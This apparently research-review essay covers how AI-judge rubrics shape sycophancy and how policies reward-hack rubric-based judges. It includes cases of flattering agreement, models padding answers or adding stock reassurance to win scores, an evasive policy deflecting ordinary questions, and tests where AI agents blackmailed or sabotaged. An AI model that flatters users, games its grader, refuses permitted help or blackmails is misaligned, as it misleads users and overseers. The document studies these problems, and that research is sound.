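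The average difference of 2.95 points is modest. A policy trained with a neutral judge reached 37.89 per cent, so the emphasised rubrics added about two points and the opposing ones removed about one. The difference grew throughout training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, with no sign that it had stopped. Most individual policies were not clearly distinguishable from the neutral one, so the best evidence of an effect is that all 20 pairs differed in the same direction.

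The opposing rubrics rewarded direct correction, and some rewarded "blunt honesty", yet they reduced inappropriate agreement by only a point. None of the claims in the test messages was simply valid, so the test could not show whether the policies trained on them had become harsh with users who were right. A developer would need to know that before adopting such a rubric.

### What the wording did

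Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random from the same catalogue. This time, emphasising self-expression or context-awareness increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising realistic expectations, intellectual objectivity, data responsibility or clinical precision reduced it. They therefore say that their main result demonstrates how a rubric can cause sycophancy, but does not estimate how often this happens in practice.

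The wording of these rubrics is a plausible explanation. Under the context-awareness rubric, the judge rewarded answers that fitted the user's "evident worldview". Under the clinical precision rubric, it penalised "reassuring generalities" that replaced accurate information. Both could describe a considerate doctor, but they differ in what the judge should reward when being considerate conflicts with being accurate.

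That also separates the supportiveness rubric from Claude's constitution, which both asks for care and warns against flattery. The constitution gives a judge some reason to reject an answer that validates a false claim, though Gemma's rankings show that a judge may not act on it. Gaebler and colleagues got a reliable improvement only when they gave sycophancy its own score and set the penalty themselves.

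### One broad principle

Writing separate principles for every kind of flattery would be laborious and would always miss some cases. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single broad principle could replace them in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. The study is old and used models far weaker than today's, but it is still one of the few direct comparisons between broad and specific principles.

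Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic wrote nine versions of the instruction to do what is best for humanity. In one, the judge had to choose the answer that would appeal to a person "only concerned with and seeking to promote human welfare". For each comparison, a judge received one version at random and chose between two answers. The team then trained a preference model on about 98,000 of these choices and compared it with another model trained using principles that targeted five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation.

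The broad principles worked nearly as well as the specific ones on most tests related to these traits. They did worst on statements in which an AI insists on its own identity, where the preference model chose the safer answer only about 60 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that such statements are less closely connected to the good of humanity. Flattery was not among the five traits, but a kind remark about someone's poem seems just as loosely connected, so a judge might have equal difficulty deriving a rule about flattery from the broad principles. These principles became effective only in the largest preference model, with 175 billion parameters, and today's much more capable judges might do better.

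*Alignment as Jurisprudence* also reports the advantage over human feedback in detecting harm. That result came from a test of 500 pairs of answers. Four crowdworkers had agreed on which answer in each pair was less harmful, so human agreement was still the standard.

Training policies against the preference models exposed a weakness. One policy, which learned only from the broad principles without human data on helpfulness, performed reasonably for about 250 steps of reinforcement learning, then became increasingly evasive. When asked what it would do to protect something essential for its survival, it declined to advise on such complex matters and told the user to consult trusted human experts. Crowdworkers, whom the researchers had told to mark down evasive answers, rated this policy as progressively less helpful and eventually less harmless, but it was the most harmless of all by an automated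 harm score.

Adding an equal number of human comparisons about helpfulness removed the evasiveness. The resulting policy was about as helpful as one trained with the original constitutional method and nearly as harmless. But the comparisons came from crowdworkers choosing what they found helpful, which could introduce a preference for flattery. A developer who relied on the broad principles alone would risk a model that refers every distressed user elsewhere, but adding human comparisons would bring back the source of reward that the principles were supposed to replace.

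### Votes for the people who are absent

A judge that considers only the user's interests may endorse conduct that harms someone else. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng et al., 2026) suggests that this one-sided attention partly causes flattery in personal advice. The paper notes that constitutions have tended to focus on safety and have not been enough to solve the problem. It proposes replacing the description of good behaviour with a procedure that gives a vote to the people affected by the user's actions.

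A frozen copy of the model reads the user's message, lists people whose interests are at stake and keeps the three most relevant. When a user asked whether they could let AI write their conference reviews, it kept the papers' authors, the chair responsible for the reviews and the user's partner. The model then writes ten candidate answers, some from these people's perspectives, because ordinary sampling produces few that disagree with the user. The frozen copy decides whether each answer endorses the user's action or pushes back, and whether the user and each of the three people would accept that stance. During training, an answer that all four accept ranks above one that any of them rejects. The method needs no human labels and no stronger model.

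Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues applied it to four families of open models. On general requests for advice, the goal was for the models to endorse users as often as human advisers did. On the other tests, the ideal result was zero.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| General advice: distance from the human endorsement rate | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| User states an intention to cause harm: model endorses it | 34.4% | 3.4% |
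| Forum blamed the poster: model clears the poster | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Each side tells its own version of a conflict: model clears both | 62.9% | 26.6% |

The first two measures count only answers that take an explicit stance. When users said they intended to cause harm, Qwen3-8B, one of the original models, took a stance in 15.7 per cent of its answers before training and 85.5 per cent after. Much of the change therefore came from the model openly criticising plans it had previously not judged. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider this an improvement, because people often read silence as approval. They also trained a model to stay neutral. When a user admitted cheating on his girlfriend, that model told him his feelings were valid and did not discuss what he had done.

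On the forum posts, the trained model blamed more of the people the community had cleared than the other methods did, although its errors were roughly balanced when both sides told their stories. Some trained models also began to describe their own hurt feelings, as though they were the injured party, and needed another round of training to stop.

In the anniversary quarrel, a simulated partner could veto answers, which would make it harder for the model to call the partner selfish because of one forgotten date. But if the partner had been cruel for years, the simulated partner might veto the answer the user most needed to hear. The user can also veto answers, so the most bitter conflicts may have no answer that everyone accepts. Training needs an accepted answer to prefer, so the model would learn little from those conversations and more from quarrels the parties could settle.

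The simulated votes also depend on a model that may itself be flattering or biased and that has only the user's account of the partner. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues based their targets on crowd judgments, many from Reddit, and take no position on which answer would be best for a user's social or psychological well-being.

### The missing comparison with human feedback

These experiments show that a developer can change how much a model flatters by changing what the AI judge rewards. Scoring flattery separately and fixing the sign of its weight helped, and so did giving absent people a veto. Rubrics that rewarded validation or penalised disagreement backfired, even under names such as supportiveness and social harmony. None of the four studies trained the same model on both AI judgments and human choices and compared the results on flattery, so we don't know whether any of the better rubrics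 leads to less flattery than training on human choices.

Gaebler and colleagues compared the rankings from their fitted rewards with those of five public reward models trained on preference data. On the trade-off between helpfulness and harm, the rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with the public models about as closely as the public models agreed with each other. Agreement was lower for GPT-OSS and on the other tests, including feedback on texts. Gaebler and colleagues warn that close agreement isn't necessarily good, since models trained on preferences may reward sycophancy. They did not train policies against the public models to see which rewards led to more flattery.

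Gaebler and colleagues did train policies against such models in an experiment on gender bias. Each model judge chose whether to recommend to a person a job in an occupation dominated by women or one dominated by men. The researchers then altered a growing share of these choices to follow the stereotype, and trained both the public reward models and their own rubric on the altered choices. Policies trained with the public models copied the bias, while those trained with the rubric changed little.

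The rubric's protection probably would not extend to flattery. Its discrimination item records whether a model treats people differently but not whom the difference favours, so no weight on that item could express a preference for the stereotype. The sycophancy item, however, records whether a response leans toward what the user wants to hear. If raters rewarded flattery, a rubric fitted to their choices could end up rewarding it too, as the rubric fitted to Gemma's rankings did. The constraint on signs would block this whether the choices came from people or from an AI judge.

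Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their method mainly with prompts, such as an instruction to be critical, and with the model trained to be neutral. They also report that models trained with access to the target labels did not become less sycophantic. Those labels include the forum's verdicts on who was in the wrong, which are human judgments but not a rater's choices between two answers. Kundu and colleagues did compare AI feedback with human feedback, but on harm.

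Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained their policies on 30,823 prompts from the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena collections, each of which came with a human choice between two answers. They left out the choices, so they could compare their rubrics with each other and with a neutral judge, but not with the people who had judged answers to the same prompts. Adding that comparison would not have required much new data.

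## How trained models exploit a judge's rubric

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained policies on different rubrics, and the policies were still diverging when training stopped after 1,000 steps. Longer training also gives a policy more chances to find answers that raise the reward without improving the quality it is meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen even when the principles are sensible and the judge grades ordinary answers accurately.

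### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise.

A judge's score combines an answer's true quality with bias and noise. Bias is what the judge adds for features it happens to favour, such as length or a flattering tone, and noise is random variation from one grading to the next. A policy can't learn to increase the noise in its scores, because nothing in the answer predicts it. Bias depends on how the answer reads, so a policy that tries many wordings may well find some that increase it. Hacking occurs when training raises the average bias while average true quality stalls or falls.

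Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the score of any answer that ends with reassurance, and one in a hundred of the untrained model's answers do. The average bias is 0.005, and a check on a few hundred ordinary answers would find almost nothing wrong with the judge. During training, the reassuring answers beat other answers to the same prompt and become more common. Once every answer ends with reassurance, the average bias is 0.5, a hundred times as large, although the judge hasn't changed.

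Nobody can observe true quality in ordinary training, so Wang and colleagues built a known bias into the reward. One AI judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second checked for one chosen feature, which earned a 0.5 bonus. They treated the first judge's score as true quality. When two of the researchers graded a sample of answers themselves, their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale. The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on either detailed writing instructions or the medical conversations in HealthBench.

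The four features were particular words, a rigid format, praise for the answer itself, and a polite or reassuring closing. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. It did so earliest for reassuring closings on medical questions, at step 68, compared with step 460 for self-praise on the same questions. The model's HealthBench score rose from 42.8 before training to 47.4 after training without a bonus, but only to 43.2 after training with the bonus for reassurance. On writing instructions, the policy never learned to exploit the reassurance bonus, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because it seldom wrote such closings there.

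The policy also exploited a feature sooner when good answers already tended to contain it. Early in training on medical questions, reassuring closings were about as common in good answers as in poor ones, while self-praise was more common in poor ones. Six runs are too few to establish this pattern, but it is worrying for emotional support, where good answers often contain some reassurance. A smaller bonus only delayed the hacking. For a favoured closing phrase on medical questions, it began at step 70 with a bonus of 1 and at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3. The researchers added the preference for reassurance themselves, so the experiment shows how quickly a policy can exploit such a preference, but not whether ordinary judges have it.

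### Credit for things the answer did not do

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the errors judges make naturally, without introducing artificial ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric of weighted yes-or-no criteria, and the reward was the share of the total weight that an answer earned. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak judge, and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. On the model's medical answers before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of three leading models on 82.9 per cent of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1 per cent.

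Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members judged unmet. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on scientific ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent on medical questions and between 19 and 28 per cent on scientific ones, with no upward trend. Policies with up to 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini about as much as the smallest one did.

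The 39 per cent at the start is the share of the judge's credits that were wrong. It is much higher than the 10.3 per cent of all medical criteria that the judge wrongly credited before training, because the untrained model's answers failed most criteria and so earned few credits. Training reinforces what the judge credits, and an overall accuracy figure does not show how many of those credits are wrong.

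Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify the causes of 53,447 errors in which a judge credited an answer with meeting a criterion it had not met. In 36 per cent, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35 per cent, the answer only implied what the criterion required. In most of the rest, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were almost the same.

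The panel may also have been wrong to reject some of the credits in the runs trained with GPT-OSS-120B, because that judge matched experts about as well as the panel members did on a separate set of expert-marked medical answers. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger. It matched the experts less well, and HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, showed the same decline. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 21.4 to 29.3 on HealthBench by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.6.

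### High marks for worse answers

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a bad answer if the rubric leaves out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge with the original model's answers. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it did not. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

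| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Less than 9 per cent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. After training, the model's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more claims, including more false ones. The model improved most on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor. It met these 60.4 per cent of the time, up from 25.6 per cent, but its safety rating fell slightly.

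The judges who worked without the rubrics still had written instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Some of the reversal therefore comes from a second written standard that penalises what the rubrics encouraged. Mahmoud and colleagues also did not ask patients which answers served them better. Still, few people would defend a medical rubric that makes a model's answers longer and less accurate.

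### Changing the judge or the rubric

Overall quality, rated without the rubrics, fell less when the judge was stronger. Training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge lowered it by 2.26 points on medical questions and 1.65 on scientific ones, while training with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B lowered it by 0.95 and 0.31. Even then, the original model won most comparisons made without the rubrics, because a better judge applies an incomplete rubric more faithfully but doesn't grade on the criteria the rubric leaves out.

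Another option is to make the rubric a less predictable target. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random fraction f of the criteria at each training step and score answers on the rest. All the answers to a prompt face the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Let wₖ be the weight of criterion k, δₖ the difference between an answer's result on it and the average for the group of answers, and mₖ either 1 if the criterion stays or 0 if it goes. The answer's lead over the group is

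lead = m₁w₁δ₁ + m₂w₂δ₂ + … + mₖwₖδₖ.

If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, every answer's average lead shrinks by a factor of 1 − f, which GRPO's rescaling cancels. The variance of the lead is f(1 − f) times the sum of wₖ²δₖ². Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With f = 0.5, both have an average lead of 2, but the variance is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. The reward for a trick that satisfies one criterion therefore varies more than the reward for a broadly better answer, so a policy should learn the trick more slowly. The researchers offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

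One study trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade its answers on separate benchmarks. When training used the full rubric, GPT-4o-mini's score for the medical answers rose to 72 per cent, while Claude's peaked at 31.2 per cent and then fell. When about half the criteria were dropped, Claude's average score late in training was 2.0 points higher on medical questions and 7.0 points higher on scientific ones. The peaks were similar, so the benefit came from a slower decline. On scientific questions, the model's score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria gave worse results than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric remained.

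Many rubrics also state the same requirement several times. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each drops out half the time, all three drop out together only one time in eight. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a unit, which gained a further 0.8 points on medical questions and 1.5 on scientific ones.

Nearly all of these results come from one training run per setting. The researchers repeated only one run, in which they trained a smaller model on medical questions with ordinary dropout, and the two scores were 23.1 and 26.2. That 3.1-point difference is bigger than the 2.0 points that dropout gained for the larger model on those questions, so the medical gain could easily be luck. The gain on scientific questions is more convincing because it was larger and dropout helped models of all three sizes.

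In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to repair the rubric before training begins. A language model writes a poor answer that meets every criterion. If the question asks for the capital of France, for example, the answer could name Paris but place it in Asia, and a rubric that checks only the city would give it full marks. A second model confirms that the flaw is serious, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The revision is accepted only if the poor answer now loses marks and a reviewing model agrees that the new rubric preserves the other valid criteria. The cycle runs up to seven times.

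The researchers tested how often grading with a rubric gave the higher score to the better of two answers, using test sets on general chat, mathematics, code and safety. Revised rubrics did so 77.09 per cent of the time, compared with 70.11 per cent for unrevised ones and 73.97 per cent for the best rival method. Writing out a bad answer mattered, since a version of the method that only described possible flaws reached 71.69 per cent. The revised rubrics were barely longer than the originals.

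The researchers then trained three small models on 2,000 user queries and compared the results on five benchmark measures. The revised rubrics came first in 13 of the 15 comparisons, including all that controlled for length or style. Since padding and heavy formatting are common ways to exploit a rubric, Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this "indirect evidence" that their method reduces hacking. Unlike Mahmoud and colleagues, they did not track hacking during training.

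### The same failures in a rubric for care

These experiments mostly concern medical, scientific and general questions, and none of the four studies set out to test emotional support. The following example is an inference, with an invented rubric and numbers. Suppose a developer writes four criteria for replies to people in distress. Expressing concern earns 2 points, and pointing to support outside the conversation earns 2. Naming a conclusion that the user's account does not support, and explaining why, earns 3. Endorsing such a conclusion has a weight of −1, so an answer earns 1 point by avoiding it. The reward is the total divided by 8.

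The user with the forgotten anniversary could get one of three replies. The first is a stock reply saying that the user's feelings matter, there are two sides to every story and a counsellor might help. The second adds the token disagreement that one forgotten date proves little because people forget things. The third says that it must have hurt, explains why the date alone proves little, asks what the partner said before walking out and suggests a way to raise the subject that evening. It doesn't mention a counsellor, because nothing so far calls for one.

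| Reply | Concern | Outside support | Reasoned disagreement | No endorsement | Reward from a lenient judge | Reward from a strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases | 2 | 2 | 3 if lenient, 0 if strict | 1 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Stock phrases and a token disagreement | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Specific to the quarrel | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A lenient judge credits "two sides to a story" as a reasoned disagreement, although the reply neither names a conclusion nor explains what is wrong with it. In about a third of the wrong credits that Mahmoud and colleagues sorted, the judge similarly accepted something that the answer only implied. A stricter judge avoids this error, but even with no mistakes it gives the token disagreement full marks. The reply that might help the user comes last in one column and second in the other, and the rubric does not reward finding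 out what happened. A policy that learned to write the top-scoring reply could send it to everyone, including a user whose partner really has been cruel for years.

The remedies would help only in part. When dropout removes the criterion about outside support, the specific reply can only tie with the winning one, because it meets no criterion that the other fails. Adversarial revision could do better, since a model might write the formula as an attack and the repair might add a criterion for using details of the quarrel. But the model that confirms flaws would first have to classify a warm, balanced reply as a failure, and if it favors such replies as the judge does, the rubric would not change. The policy might also learn to add a stock question. Gaebler and colleagues' sycophancy penalty would miss the formula, since the model would send the same reply whatever the user wanted to hear.

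Mahmoud and colleagues' policy learned to recommend seeing a doctor far more often without getting a higher safety rating. That recommendation is close to the referral in the stock reply. Wang and colleagues' policy learned to add reassurance faster than it learned any other trick. In Yang, Guo and colleagues' tests, the criteria closest to care were about whether a medical answer takes account of the user's situation. Dropping half the criteria raised the share the larger model met from 31.3 to 44.0 per cent, but the next smaller model's share barely changed, from 34.0 to 34.5 per cent.

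A developer might also fail to notice the formula, because a sympathetic phrase looks harmless in any single answer. Wang and colleagues tested two monitors that looked for hacking by reading three answers at each of 16 points in training. Both missed the hacking in all three medical runs where it occurred, including the one with reassuring closings. A language-model agent that could compare answers from early and late in training caught all six cases and estimated that the reassuring closings began at step 75, seven steps after the reference point.

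## Constitution-guided grading at the laboratories

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic looked for flattery and formulaic sympathy in real users' conversations with Claude, then used a judge guided by its constitution to try to correct what it found. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes both steps. Anthropic designed the study, ran it on its own models and reported the results itself.

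### 38,000 requests for advice

For the study, Anthropic randomly sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them to unique users, leaving about 639,000. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, then found about 38,000 in which people asked what they themselves should do, such as whether to take a job. Health and wellness accounted for 27 per cent of these, careers for 26, relationships for 12 and personal finance for 11.

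An automatic grader then checked the conversations for sycophancy, based on whether Claude would push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. Anthropic reports sycophancy in 9 per cent of the conversations overall, 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Often Claude had agreed that an absent person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. In other conversations, Claude helped users see romantic interest in ordinary friendliness at their request.

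The spirituality figure is hard to interpret. Someone who asks how to pray about a difficult decision may want advice that takes their faith for granted, and a grader looking for frankness could mistake such advice for flattery. Anthropic chose to work on relationships, the topic with the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Anthropic's percentages imply about 1,100, roughly a third of all sycophantic conversations, although relationships made up an eighth of conversations overall.

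Anthropic gives two reasons why Claude was more sycophantic in conversations about relationships. Claude hears only one side of the story, and users push back more often, in 21 per cent of relationship conversations compared with an average of 15 per cent in other areas. Across all areas, Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations with pushback and 9 per cent of those without. If pushback adds nine percentage points to the chance of sycophancy, six more conversations with pushback in every hundred would raise the rate by only about half a point, but the gap between relationships and other areas is about 18 points. The link with pushback is also partly built into the measure, which counts giving way when challenged as a form of sycophancy. The one-sided story seems the better explanation, and it is harder to fix because Claude can't ask the partner.

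### Two answers and a grader

To build the training data, Anthropic identified the ways people push back in conversations where Claude gives in, such as criticising its first assessment or supplying a flood of one-sided detail. It used these patterns to write synthetic conversations about relationships. For each one, the model in training wrote two answers, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well each followed the constitution. Anthropic used this data to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

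The procedure resembles the second stage of Constitutional AI, but the judge now grades personal advice, which human raters graded in 2022. The user with the forgotten anniversary would be a typical case. Anthropic does not say how the grades became a reward, how many scenarios it used or which passages of the constitution the grader saw. Those details matter because the constitution warns against both flattery and paternalism.

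The judge is also only one source of Claude's rewards. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that it generally determines what counts as an appropriate answer in reinforcement learning by combining human preference data with data generated from its own thinking about Claude's ideal character. The statement concerned conversations about suicide and other sensitive subjects, on which Anthropic's in-house experts also advise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report that accompanied the model's release in July, still lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers. Claude's behaviour therefore reflects both approval and written principles, in proportions that nobody outside the company knows.

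Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, provide better evidence that checking answers against the constitution can change a model, though on a different problem. They studied tests in which a fictional AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to reach its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests. The Anthropic researchers first trained it on conversations, selected by an AI judge, in which the assistant had resisted such a temptation. The rate fell only to 15 per cent. Selecting conversations by the score of the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well. The researchers think that the preference model, like Claude, had a poor sense of how to behave in such situations.

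The researchers then tried conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and wanted advice. Claude drafted an answer, reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to follow that section as closely as possible. A model trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved about 1 per cent of the time. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no training. So the constitution helped most when Claude used it to write a better answer. A judge that chooses among existing answers can do no better than the best of them, and if it has only two, both may flatter the user.

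Kutasov and colleagues did not measure flattery, and blackmail is much more clearly wrong than siding with someone in a quarrel. They also list "finding a way to ensure rewards are consistent with the constitution" as an unsolved problem.

### The stress test

To check the relationship training, Anthropic collected real conversations about personal guidance in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through the feedback button. Anthropic gave the new model part of each conversation as though it had written the earlier replies itself, a technique called prefilling. This makes it harder for the new model to avoid sycophancy, because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said already.

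Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, and the rate also fell across the other kinds of guidance. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went back and forth when the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 said the texts were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had been describing anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. In another, a user asked for an estimate of their intelligence based on a piece of their writing. Sonnet 4.6 flattered them, while Mythos Preview said it did not have enough information to judge.

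The improvement outside relationships is encouraging, because training on scenarios that resemble a test can improve the test result and little else. Kutasov and colleagues found this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. After training on imitations of the blackmail test, it almost stopped blackmailing but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement. Many things change between one model and the next, and "without a counterfactual we can't make causal claims" about how much the data contributed. Measuring its effect would require a copy of Opus 4.7 trained the same way but without the synthetic relationship conversations. This would be expensive for a full-sized model, but Kutasov and colleagues routinely made comparisons of this kind by further training Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

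The selection of conversations may also favour newer models. Anthropic chose conversations that earlier Claude models had handled badly, so the test concentrates on those models' weaknesses. A new model that was equally sycophantic overall, but had different weaknesses, would score better on it. The size of this effect depends on which models wrote the original replies, and Anthropic says only that they were from prior generations.

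*Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a news article on the model's system card, reports that Anthropic's expert testers found the model prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback", the failure that the relationship training was meant to correct. On Anthropic's automated tests, its sycophancy score was very similar to those of earlier Claude models. These findings are compatible with a halved rate on one test, but a reader who saw only the halved rate would think the problem much closer to solved.

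### Claude grading Claude

In the guidance study, Claude models wrote the answers that users received, graded answers during training, and classified the results before and after training. Anthropic says its automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, may have miscategorised conversations. If the training grader and the classifier both miss the same kind of flattery, training can make the model flatter users in that way more often, and the measurements will still show an improvement.

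Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 100 answers agree bluntly with the user and 10 agree subtly, for instance by asking gentle questions that all assume the user's partner is at fault. The classifier catches 80 per cent of the blunt cases and 20 per cent of the subtle ones. The training grader has the same weakness, so training removes most of the blunt agreement and replaces some of it with subtle agreement.

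| | Blunt agreement | Subtle agreement | True total | Total that the classifier reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 10 | 30 | 18 |
| After training | 5 | 20 | 25 | 8 |

The reported rate falls by more than half, while the true rate falls by a sixth. Nothing suggests that this happened to Opus 4.7, but Anthropic's published results would look much the same if it had.

Self-preference could add a further error if a Claude judge is lenient toward the way Claude models show care. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, the first Claude model to do so since Opus 4.7. The test does not cover self-preference when the judge sees no such label, which is the usual case in training.

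Three things make the evaluation less circular. The training grader applied the constitution, while the classifier looked for four specific behaviours, so they used different standards, though they may have shared tendencies. The classifier was also an older model than the ones it assessed. Finally, Anthropic says that it revised its instructions to the graders and manually verified "a small subset of grading outcomes" from conversations that users had shared as feedback and given permission to review. That check covered the same kind of material as the stress test, but not the random sample behind the 9, 25 and 38 per cent figures, which Anthropic's staff could not read for privacy reasons. People who send feedback may have different conversations from people who don't. The post also does not give the number of conversations checked or the rate at which reviewers agreed with the classifier.

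Avoiding this circularity would take judgments from people who don't work for Anthropic. They could read answers from Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to the same shared conversations, in random order and without knowing which model wrote each one, and mark those that endorse something the user's account can't support. Anthropic could then publish how often its classifier agreed with them. A judge from another company would cost less, but it might also be swayed by gentle phrasing. For conversations about health, the readers could be clinicians, since researchers have already begun to measure how often clinicians agree with AI judges.

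Even perfect labels would only show whether Claude flattered people. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked instead. About 22 per cent of users mentioned that they had sought other support, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources, and some said they had turned to AI because they could not afford or reach a professional. Anthropic proposes to interview people after they have received guidance. These interviews would be the first measurement in this line of work to include what happened afterwards, though people may also overrate advice they liked.

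### Safeguards for people in distress

Anthropic's December 2025 account covers a narrower group of users, those who discuss suicide or self-harm and those who may be losing touch with reality. Some of the measures it describes don't depend on how the model answers. A small classifier scans conversations on Claude.ai and, when it detects a possible crisis, shows a banner with helplines and local services. Claude's system prompt also contains guidance on sensitive conversations.

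Anthropic ran its tests without those instructions to see what the model itself had learned. The table gives the share of responses about suicide and self-harm that Anthropic rated appropriate. Opus 4.1 is the older model.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer invented conversations | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversations from older models, continued mid-way | 36% | 73% | 91% |

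The single-message test barely distinguished the models. Large differences appeared only in conversations of several turns, where a model has to ask questions, offer resources without being overbearing and avoid being swayed by earlier messages. A judge that grades one reply to one message during training could miss most of the difference between Opus 4.1 and its successors.

Anthropic used an automated audit to test for sycophancy. One Claude model plays a user through dozens of exchanges, another model grades the transcript, and people spot-check the grades. The three Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than Opus 4.1 (lower is better). They also scored better than every other leading model at the time on Petri, a publicly released version of the audit.

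The same models scored much lower when Anthropic asked them to continue real conversations in which an older Claude may have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course 10 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5 per cent and Haiku 4.5 37 per cent. Anthropic used a broad set of conversations without selecting the bad ones, so in many of them there may have been nothing to correct, and the figures are not failure rates. The order of the models is more informative, because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, found in testing that this "can sometimes feel excessive to the user", and reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. It describes the result as a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy.

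A rubric's weights settle this choice, and Anthropic seems to have set them partly by how the pushback felt to users. That may have been right, since scolding someone for a reasonable plan does them no good, and people who find a model tiresome may stop asking for advice they need. But users in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also preferred the replies that left them less willing to apologise. To distinguish excessive pushback from useful pushback, Anthropic would have to know how the advice turned out.

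### The latest system cards

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, and the 2026 cards mostly report steady results on wellbeing. Anthropic found Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 and gave it a particularly high score for adherence to the constitution. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported mental health results comparable to those of Opus 5. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic claimed the best scores of any model to date on the automated audit, but acknowledged that the testing "still has limits". METR and another outside evaluator also tested Opus 5.5 before release, but Anthropic does not say that either looked at flattery or emotional support.

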